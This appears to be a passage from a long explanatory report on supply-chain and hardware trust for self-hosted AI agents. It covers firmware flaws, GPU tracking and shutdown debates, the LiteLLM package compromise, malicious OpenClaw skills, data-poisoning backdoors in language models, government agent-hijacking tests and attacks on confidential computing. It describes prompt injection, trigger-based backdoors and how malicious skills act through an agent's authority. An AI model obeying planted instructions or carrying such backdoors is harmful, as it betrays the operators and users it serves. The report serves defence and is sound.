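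AMI released patches on 11 March 2025, and the security company Greenbone reported that HPE and Lenovo had already issued updates. An owner generally has to wait for the manufacturer's update, because each manufacturer adapts MegaRAC to its own hardware and releases its own version. On 25 June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers have exploited. NIST's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, shows a deadline of 16 July for applying the fix or stopping use of the product. The listing came fifteen weeks after AMI's patch, so a diligent owner had time to fix the flaw. But an update doesn't necessarily remove an intruder who got in before it and altered other firmware.

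The flaw resembled one that Eclypsium disclosed in 2023. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*, it is unclear whether AMI's earlier patch was incomplete.

At Supermicro, a large manufacturer of AI servers, the problem was incomplete patches. In January 2025 the company patched three flaws in how its controllers check new firmware. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how Binarly, another firmware security company, found a way around one of the patches and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. The controller uses a table in the update file to find the parts it should check. A crafted file could direct it to a false table in a region that the signature did not cover, and the controller would then accept altered firmware as genuine.

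The two new flaws scored 6.6 and 6.4, which The Hacker News (2025) reported as medium severity. CISA rated the technical impact of the first as "total" but noted no exploitation as of September 2025, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). These ratings are compatible because an attacker first needs administrator access to the controller, or has to trick an administrator into installing the file. That difficulty lowers the score but is little guide to the damage a successful attack could do.

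Supermicro's fix for the second flaw was also incomplete. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that an intruder could take over the controller, get into the main operating system, remain after the controller restarts, and move on to other machines. In January 2026, Ivanov published a third post on the same faulty design, *Have you patched?*, and hoped it would be the last. A customer who installed each fix promptly could still have had a controller that would accept a forged update.

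### Alleged backdoors in Nvidia's chips

AMI and Supermicro left these openings by mistake, but governments also worry about deliberate ones. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking on exported chips but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely.

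The denial is plausible, since a hidden switch would ruin Nvidia's business abroad if anyone found it, but customers would find it hard to verify. Nvidia publishes the source code for part of its driver but keeps the source of the signed firmware that runs on the GPU secret. A later update could also change how the chip behaves. China's regulator was in much the same position as the Pentagon with Claude. Chinese companies held the machines, but the regulator still had to worry about what the supplier might do to the next version.

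In December 2025, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report in The Standard, described software Nvidia was building that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia presented it as an optional service for monitoring the performance, temperature and power use of data-centre GPUs. *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, in Outlook Business, reported that the location feature came first to the newer Blackwell chips. "There is no kill switch," the company told CNBC, in a report that Vietnam Star reposted.

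Within a year the software was no longer optional for many customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in the region had to join the monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, at all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the US Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), though Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement.

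The reason was smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he added that no company could stop the smuggling alone.

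### What a location check can establish

A location check of this kind relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. In a well-designed version, the chip signs its reply with a key stored inside it, so another machine cannot answer in its place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes a millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

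In practice, networks add delays too. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across a narrow strait, or a data centre from a warehouse on the other side of town. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person.

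Fleet Intelligence is a program that the customer installs, although Udinmwen's article calls it hardware-level tracking. A customer could presumably remove it and keep using the chips. Nvidia would then notice that the reports had stopped, and could send an inspector or refuse to sell that customer more chips. Nvidia's power over a customer abroad is therefore mostly commercial, like Anthropic's power over the operators that run its harness.

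A correct location also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and those GPUs will pass every location check. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access to deal with this. Nvidia plans to apply it to GPU servers worldwide, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

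### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of chip checking a legal requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July senators prepared to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

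Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, approved them on 3 December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act was not yet law the next day because Congress still had to release and pass the final defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The Act would allow alternatives to tracking chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept periodic inspections, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, timed location checks, or another method that the Commerce Department chooses. Faisal describes the version agreed in December as offering a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

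Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the Act's March 2026 text for giving the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirements. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner could move incriminating chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman says they have no legal experience, but the second objection is sound, and a regulation could address it by requiring inspections at short notice.

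The chip industry's main objection was that location checks might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him in private that they could make the checks work. They put nothing in writing. Nvidia has since decided to impose location checks on its own customers, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain.

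None of the methods named in the draft would switch a chip off. Foster has favoured going further, telling Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted to keep chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Faisal's account of the December agreement mentions no such requirement.

### Who would hold the off switch

A location check is a fairly small intrusion on an owner, because it tells someone else roughly where the chip is and nothing about the agent running on it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says that the checks would not enable government surveillance and that officials could approve more exports if they could confirm where the chips went. This seems right for a check that reports only location. But Fleet Intelligence also collects performance data, and a record of when a company's GPUs are busy can reveal something about its business.

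A remote shutdown would take much more control from the owner. Even an owner with open weights and its own harness would need a government's continuing consent, because the model can't run without the chips. Remote shutdown appeals to officials fighting smuggling because it would make a chip worthless to a forbidden buyer. It could also stop a criminal's agent on a private machine, where no model provider can cut it off.

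The strongest objection to shutdown mechanisms in chips is that they are hard to engineer securely. A chip that accepts shutdown orders must verify that they are genuine, usually by checking a signature. Supermicro got a signature check wrong, then got the repair wrong after outside experts had shown it the problem. A similar mistake in a shutdown mechanism could let an attacker stop every chip of one type, including those in hospitals as well as those held by smugglers. Smugglers could remove the mechanism if the manufacturer put it in firmware that owners can modify, but building it permanently into the silicon would make any flaw impossible to repair.

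Some owners would object even if the engineering were perfect. A hospital in Malaysia has no vote in American elections and little recourse in American courts, so it could reasonably ask who could order a shutdown and how quickly it could appeal. A Chinese buyer would think a compulsory shutdown mechanism confirmed what the regulator suspected in 2025. Such buyers might turn to other suppliers, and the United States would lose the influence the mechanism was meant to secure.

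### What a cloud company can check and a small operator cannot

Large cloud companies trust firmware too, but they can check more of it. Amazon and Google buy enough servers to have them made to their own designs, and both have developed security chips (Amazon's Nitro and Google's Titan) that help protect a server's firmware. Google, Microsoft and Meta have contributed to OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to products such as MegaRAC. Engineers can read and repair OpenBMC's code without waiting for a vendor. A company with thousands of identical servers can also compare them and investigate any whose firmware differs.

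The retailer has one server and relies on the manufacturer's download page for firmware. Renting from a large cloud company would probably protect the retailer better against firmware attacks, but it would give up custody of the machine. It would then have to rely on the cloud company's assurances or on remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it has loaded.

If the retailer keeps its own server, it should promptly install signed updates for the controller and the boot firmware. Routine operating system updates often leave these out, so somebody has to follow the manufacturer's security notices. If the signature check works, it blocks updates from attackers who lack the manufacturer's key, but not from the manufacturer or anyone who has stolen the key. An attacker may also be able to reinstall an older, flawed version with a valid signature, unless the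 server blocks downgrades.

The retailer should also put the controller on a separate management network that only a few administrators can reach. That would have kept attackers on the internet from reaching the login check in MegaRAC. The server also has an internal connection to the controller, which a separate network does not close. The retailer should restrict or disable that connection if the manufacturer allows it. The agent should have no route to the management network and no password for the controller, because an agent with both could reinstall the machine that is supposed to contain it.

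Before buying, the retailer can ask how long the manufacturer will supply firmware updates. Using an authorised seller and comparing the parts' serial numbers with the manufacturer's records make counterfeit or swapped components less likely, but these checks can't find a flaw the manufacturer missed or a backdoor it left on purpose. A second-hand server needs more care, because a previous owner may have altered its firmware. Reinstalling all the firmware from the manufacturer's files removes most such changes. If the retailer suspects the controller itself, it should replace the motherboard or have a specialist rewrite the firmware chip directly, because a compromised controller can report a successful update without having installed one.

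## Software, add-ons and model files brought in from outside

Once a server has sound firmware, somebody still has to install an agent on it, and nearly all of that agent comes from the internet. The retailer has to download the weights and an inference program, which loads the weights and computes the model's answers. It also needs the harness and the code packages that these programs depend on, which often depend on further packages. Most operators then add connectors, which are small programs that link an agent to a service such as a calendar or a database, and skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular job, often with scripts.

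Because the retailer has custody of the server, it can choose every one of these files, and nobody else checks them on its behalf.

| Download | How a bad copy gets in | What it gains | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A lookalike account uploads an altered copy, or somebody plants text in the training data | Influence over everything the agent asks to do | The developer's published fingerprint, for an altered copy; for planted behaviour, only testing, which may miss it |
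| Inference program | An attacker takes over the project's release system or offers a fake installer | Every prompt and answer, and the rights of the account that runs it | A signature, for a fake; a record of outgoing connections, for a genuine release gone bad |
| Harness | The same routes | The session history, the keys and the tools | The same checks |
| Code packages | An attacker steals a publisher's account, or registers a name one typing error away from a popular one | The rights of whichever program loads the package | A fixed list of versions and fingerprints, and a delay before accepting new releases |
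| Connectors | A stranger publishes a useful one, or a new owner changes an honest one | The key to the connected service, and a way to put text in front of the model | Reading the code again at each update; a key with narrow rights limits the loss |
| Skills | Anyone uploads one to an open registry | Whatever the agent may do, and sometimes whatever its owner may do | Reading the whole folder, including the set-up instructions, and a trial in an empty sandbox |

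### A bad release of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program call models from many companies in one format. An operator can also run it as a gateway between its harness and those models, in which case it handles the keys for all of them. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, somebody published a malicious version, 1.82.7, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A second, 1.82.8, followed soon after. LiteLLM (2026) later reported that both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

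The second version was worse because installing it was enough to run the malicious code, as Willison (2026) explained on the day in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. In 1.82.7 the code was in the gateway's own file and ran only when a program loaded that file. In 1.82.8 it was in a type of file that Python reads whenever it starts. The code stole credentials and could spread to Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines on which many companies run their software, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. When somebody also reported it on LiteLLM's public issue page, the owner's account closed the report as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. This suggested to FutureSearch that the attacker controlled the maintainer's account too.

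Schaumann (2026) told a security mailing list, in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, that the attacker apparently got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a program developers use to scan their software for security flaws.

Whether an operator was harmed depended mostly on its installation settings. If the retailer's list of packages specified an older version of LiteLLM, its server would have kept installing that version. If the list specified the newest version and an automatic rebuild ran during those 40 minutes, the server would have installed the bad one. Waiting a few days before accepting any new release would have avoided the attack, but it would also delay urgent security fixes unless somebody reads the notices and makes exceptions.

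### What hashes and signatures prove

Programmers call a file's fingerprint a hash and usually compute it with SHA-256. The retailer has to check its copy against a hash from a source an attacker hasn't reached, because an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

A signature also shows where software came from, as it does for firmware, unless somebody has stolen the key. It is not evidence that the developer's code is safe. The malicious version of LiteLLM came from the official index under the official name, so its hash would have matched the index's record.

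Hashes became more useful after the attack, when LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed the SHA-256 values of all the releases the project had audited. The project's team had inspected its last 20 versions by hand and found no sign of compromise, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed them independently. If the retailer's copy matches a hash on that list, it is identical to a file that somebody has examined, and the assurance comes from that examination rather than from the hash itself.

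### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, messages and calendars. It became very popular in early 2026, and thousands of add-ons for it, called skills, appeared on ClawHub, its public registry. Anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish a skill, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's emergency response team. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, and seven accounts uploaded 386 such skills on 31 January.

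Most followed one pattern, which the security company Koi (2026) described when it disclosed the campaign on 1 February. A user installs a skill that promises to summarise YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet. Its long, professional-looking documentation says under "Prerequisites" that the skill needs a helper program. On Windows, the helper is in a GitHub archive with a password that keeps antivirus software from scanning its contents. On a Mac, the user has to paste a command into the terminal. The command prints a reassuring web address, then fetches a program from the attacker's server.

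That program was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers. Because the user runs the command themselves, the program gets the user's permissions, and a sandbox around the agent does not stop it.

A few skills attacked through the agent instead. Two of them searched a prediction market as described, but around line 180 of the working code they contained a command that gave the attacker a live connection to the machine. The command ran whenever somebody used the search, so a reviewer who read only the installation steps would have missed it. Another skill reported the weather but also sent its author the file where OpenClaw keeps its keys. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto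 Networks, explains that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through sessions the agent has already logged in to, without a further break-in.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the malicious skills range from 76 to 1,184, and one headline gave a higher number. The companies that produced these figures counted different things at different times.

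| Who counted | Date in 2026 | What they examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341, of which 335 came from one campaign |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Every package in ClawHub's history, including removed ones | 1,184, from 12 accounts |
| Snyk | First published 5 February | 3,984 skills from several marketplaces | 76 confirmed payloads |
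| Koi, updated | 16 February | ClawHub after it had grown past 10,700 skills | 824 |

Koi's first figure best shows what a visitor to ClawHub faced at the time, when about one skill in eight was malicious. Antiy CERT's figure measures how much the attackers uploaded, and a single account uploaded 677 of the packages. ClawHub had removed most of them by the time Antiy published. Koi's later total is still lower than Antiy's, probably because some packages were uploaded and removed between Koi's scans, though Antiy may also have counted repeated uploads of the same skill separately.

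Counts of malicious skills depend heavily on how "malicious" is defined. Snyk (2026), another security company, announced 1,467 malicious payloads in the headline of its original post. The researchers' fuller account, *Technical Report* (2026), reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads and at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills. The headline number is 37% of the sample, so it probably covers skills with any flagged problem. Even a critical issue may come from an honest author's carelessness, so it would be wrong to count all those skills as attacks.

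Unit 42 also cites a Bitdefender Labs figure of about 17%, which is a share of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the registry's first weeks. It is not an estimate for ClawHub as a whole or for any later date.

None of these numbers is a count of victims. Antiy reported that sixty malicious packages still available on 5 February had been downloaded 14,285 times in total, but for most skills the theft also required the user to follow the instructions.

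### Checking skills at scale

ClawHub's first response was to remove skills by hand and let users report them. The site hides a skill once three users report it. Antiy called this necessary but far from sufficient. At least three people must notice a problem before reports hide a skill, and three hostile accounts could presumably hide a harmless one.

Automatic scanning is faster. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, uses the language model Gemini 3 Flash to read the whole skill, first the instructions and then any scripts. The model summarises what the skill does, such as downloading and running outside code or reading sensitive files, regardless of what the author claims. This suits skills better than a traditional virus scan because the harmful part may be a sentence in English.

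Scanners disagree widely, however. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a paper whose authors include Agustin Rivera, Michael Appel and Nir Paz of Nvidia, compares three scanners, including VirusTotal's, on 67,453 skills. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged were flagged by both. All three agreed on only 0.69% of skills, or about 465. The paper doesn't estimate how many skills are malicious, and the disagreement can't be used to estimate it, because the scanners look for different things. For the retailer, one clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would be safer but would probably exclude many harmless ones.

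A skill offered as a security scanner can itself be malicious. Koi released its own checker as a skill on ClawHub, and by 16 February it had found fake security scanners among the malicious skills. A business that needs only a handful of skills would do better to have a programmer read each one, or to write its own, since most are short.

### Model files

Downloaded model weights in some older file formats can contain program code, which runs when the inference program opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers, which removes this risk if the operator also refuses any extra code supplied with the model.

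The other risk is that somebody who influenced the model's training gave it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Nobody can read billions of weights and see how the model will behave in every situation, the way a person can read a skill or a script and see that it steals a key. The model would also behave normally in every test that left out the trigger.

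Planting a backdoor may take less than researchers used to think. Text from many websites ends up in training data, but earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the whole, which would be impractical for a model trained on much of the internet. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) from scratch. The larger models were trained on more text, with training sets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though they made up a smaller share of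 the larger training sets. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task.

The largest of these models is much smaller than the leading open-weight models, so the result may not hold at their scale. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive any later training. Still, one person could create 250 web pages in a weekend without access to the developer's machines.

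A matching hash would not reveal the poisoning, since the developer would publish and sign the poisoned model in good faith. Hashes do protect against later changes to the weights, but only if the operator knows which model it has. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points out that a company can download an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The adapted weights have a new hash that matches nothing the original developer published. The committees wrote about Chinese models and plainly want American firms to use fewer of them, but the same can happen with open weights from any country. An operator that buys a customised model should ask for the name of the original and a record of the changes.

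### Government tests of hijacking

An agent whose files are clean can still be misled by what it reads. Prompt injection is text planted in an email, a web page or a document that the agent treats as instructions. Models differ in how well they resist it, so the choice of weights matters even when nobody has tampered with them. The US standards agency, NIST, tests this resistance through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which calls a successful attack "agent hijacking".

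The first results for Chinese open-weight models were poor. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported on three models from DeepSeek. Agents using the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

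The newest hijacking results, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), are much better. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released the model in June 2026. CAISI gave each model it tested a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid instructions among them. The test used 31 publicly known attacks, four malicious tasks and three hiding places. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, CAISI picked the attack that worked best in a trial round and measured its success on new cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

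CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test covered only one task and one hiding place, so the ranking is less certain than the first result.

CAISI also tested the two groups of models under different conditions. It ran the American models with the safeguards their developers place around them, and ran the open-weight models without such safeguards, using weights it had downloaded to its own cloud servers. Some of the difference may therefore come from the safeguards and not from the weights. This is still the right comparison for the retailer, because a self-hosted model has no such safeguards unless the operator adds them.

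CAISI has since assessed the cyber capabilities of newer Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined how well Moonshot AI's model could attack other systems, and included no hijacking test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 was also about cyber capabilities. The twelvefold figure from 2025 therefore describes Chinese open-weight models in general poorly, and the GLM-5.2 result may not carry over to GLM-5.3. Neither result has any bearing on backdoors, because a model could ignore every stranger's instructions and still respond to a trigger from its training.

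### Leaving the checks to a provider

A retailer that goes back to a fully hosted agent no longer has to download weights, an inference program or a harness, but the provider still has to obtain them. It writes some of the software itself but also uses public packages, so an attack like the one on LiteLLM could reach a provider as easily as a retailer. Closed models are trained largely on data from the same internet, so the poisoning result applies to them as well. Some hosted products also use downloaded weights. In their investigation of how American companies adopt Chinese models, the House committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, whose customers may never have downloaded a model themselves.

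When a provider hosts the agent, the provider checks outside components instead of the operator, and a large provider can usually do this better. It can employ people to review packages, hold back new releases and watch for odd connections. But a harmful component that it misses may reach every customer at once. A self-hosting operator that locked its software versions in February would not have been affected by the LiteLLM incident in March.

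Hosting helps least with skills and connectors, because the customer often still chooses them. In its audit, Snyk warned users of Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as well as users of OpenClaw. If the agent runs in the provider's sandbox, a malicious skill can't easily reach the files on the customer's laptop, but it can use any keys and documents the customer has given the agent. Hosting doesn't stop fake prerequisites, because the customer pastes the command into a terminal on their own computer.

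Hosted models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. In a public contest involving CAISI, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, people tried to hijack agents built on leading models. Some attack strategies worked on several model families, including closed ones. Unlike a small operator, a provider can add filters and retrain a model that proves weak.

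## Proving what runs on a machine someone else holds

A customer that leaves these checks to a provider usually has only the provider's word that they were done. Remote attestation gives the customer some evidence. The server's processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash, which the customer checks before sending anything confidential. Companies usually combine attestation with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a running program's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. If both work, a customer can use a machine without trusting everyone who works for its owner.

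### From a measurement to a key

Suppose the retailer needs a larger open-weight model than its own server can run, so it rents a machine from a cloud company. It doesn't want that company to read its customer records. It packs the harness, the inference program and the model into a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share one physical server with others, and keeps the records encrypted. Then:

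1. The processor loads the virtual machine into encrypted memory and computes a hash of what it has loaded, which engineers call the measurement.
2. The processor puts the measurement into a report, adds the version of its own firmware and a random number that the retailer has just sent, and signs the report with a key that no other chip has. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
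3. The retailer's computer checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It compares the measurement with the value that the retailer worked out when it built the virtual machine, and rejects firmware with known flaws.
4. If everything matches, the retailer's computer sends the key to the customer records, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can open it.

If a cloud employee altered the harness to copy every prompt, the measurement would change and the machine would not receive the key. The prompts and weights also pass through the GPU, so it signs its own report with a key that Nvidia certifies.

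### The companies behind the signature

AMD calls its version of this protection SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a user of AMD's version still has to trust AMD, which supplies the firmware at the root of the system. The user also has to trust the company hosting the running server, but only not to attack it physically, and relies on the encryption and signature methods being sound. In most clouds, the company that holds the server also runs the software that manages the virtual machines, so the customer trusts the company not to tamper with the hardware but does not trust its software. An administrator using that software should not be able to read the retailer's records, but a technician with physical access to the running server might.

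### Apple's servers, and then Google's

The retailer knew which measurement to expect because it had built the software. Someone using a provider's software needs another way to find out which code a given measurement corresponds to.

Apple uses a public log of software releases to prove what runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers. The service handles requests that are too demanding for a model on an iPhone, and the servers have to decrypt each request because a model can't work on encrypted text. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of the design, explains that the phone encrypts a request only to servers whose attested measurement matches a release in the log. Nobody can remove a release from the log without detection. The servers have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it.

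Apple publishes the compiled software of every production release, so outside researchers can take it apart and check that it matches the log. It publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts. Apple can also take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, so new software can process people's requests for weeks before outsiders see it. In this original design, Apple makes the chips, holds the servers and writes the phone software that checks the attestation. The arrangement therefore protects well against a rogue administrator or a quiet change of policy, but less well against a decision by Apple as a whole, although such a decision would probably leave public evidence.

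Apple planned for attackers who can open a server. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of the system that prepares the servers for use. In case these protections fail, requests carry no user identity, a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and only a small set of servers can decrypt any one request. Someone who broke into a single server would get a small share of the traffic and could not choose whose requests it contained.

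In the summer of 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to machines it doesn't hold. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version in Google's data centres for the hardest tasks, including agents' use of tools. This version uses Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud says the software managing the virtual machines is open source. Apple still decides which software its customers' phones will accept, publishes the compiled releases, and offers researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer preview, so the earliest users had fewer of them.

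Apple keeps its own tamper-evident register of every piece of Google hardware in the service. It requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not break the chain. That is right for a key stolen from one vendor, but less certain for Google, which makes the Titan chip and has the Intel and Nvidia parts in its own buildings, where its staff could in principle attack them directly.

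Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced a layer of persistent memory for it. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the aim as continuity across a user's devices. Memory makes an assistant more useful, but the keys to that memory have to outlast the conversation, and anyone who obtained them would get months of a user's history instead of one request. Apple's original design avoids this problem by deleting everything after each reply.

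### Closed weights in the customer's building

A developer can use the same four steps to protect its model from a customer. Google, for example, offers Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can run in their own data centres. A bank that is not allowed to send its records to an outside company could buy a closed model to run in its own data centre.

Under confidential computing, the developer would ship the weights encrypted. When the bank's server started, its processor and GPUs would sign reports containing measurements of their software, and the developer's system would compare these with the measurements of its approved software. It would release the key only if they matched, and the weights would be readable only inside the protected hardware.

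The bank would have physical custody but only some of the powers that usually come with it. It could see its own prompts, the answers and everything the agent did in the sandbox, and it could cut the power. It could not copy the weights, retrain them or remove a refusal that the developer had trained into them. If the server had to fetch the key from the developer at each start, the developer could end the service by refusing to send it. If the bank's network had no outside connection, the key would have to be on site, and the bank could keep the model running against the developer's wishes.

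The bank could keep its records in the building because the model runs there, whereas the retailer sent its records out to Claude even when it hosted the harness itself.

### Cheap attacks on expensive hardware

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing. Each used a device fitted inside the server, and the parts were cheap.

| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What it defeated |
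|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with the older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | The server itself, or tampering before delivery | Intel SGX attestation, also with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The server itself, and control of its operating system | Intel SGX and TDX attestation, secrets inside AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines, and Nvidia's GPU attestation, with the newer DDR5 memory |

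Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff or a government could carry it out without leaving a trace. Another attack, WireTap, extracted the key that signs attestation reports (Underhill, 2025, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). An attacker with that key can pass off any machine as genuine SGX hardware.

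*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) went furthest, obtaining attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs on an unprotected GPU, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

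The result on Nvidia's attestation should worry a developer of closed weights more than the other results. A dishonest customer could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the developer's system would send that machine the key, so the customer would not have to extract the weights from protected hardware.

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such physical attacks were out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) ruled out mitigations for the same reason. AMD had given a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its notice on a report by a team that included KU Leuven researchers.

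These answers are consistent with what the companies promise in their technical documents, if not with the impression that "confidential computing" gives a buyer. According to Intel (2026), a paper revised in April 2026, the company's memory encryption protects against hostile software that tries to read data, tamper with it or replay old data. Against physical attacks, it offers only partial secrecy, no protection from replay, and partial protection from tampering in only one of its two modes. The partial secrecy holds against an attacker who sees the encrypted memory once, as after a theft, but not against one who can watch it change.

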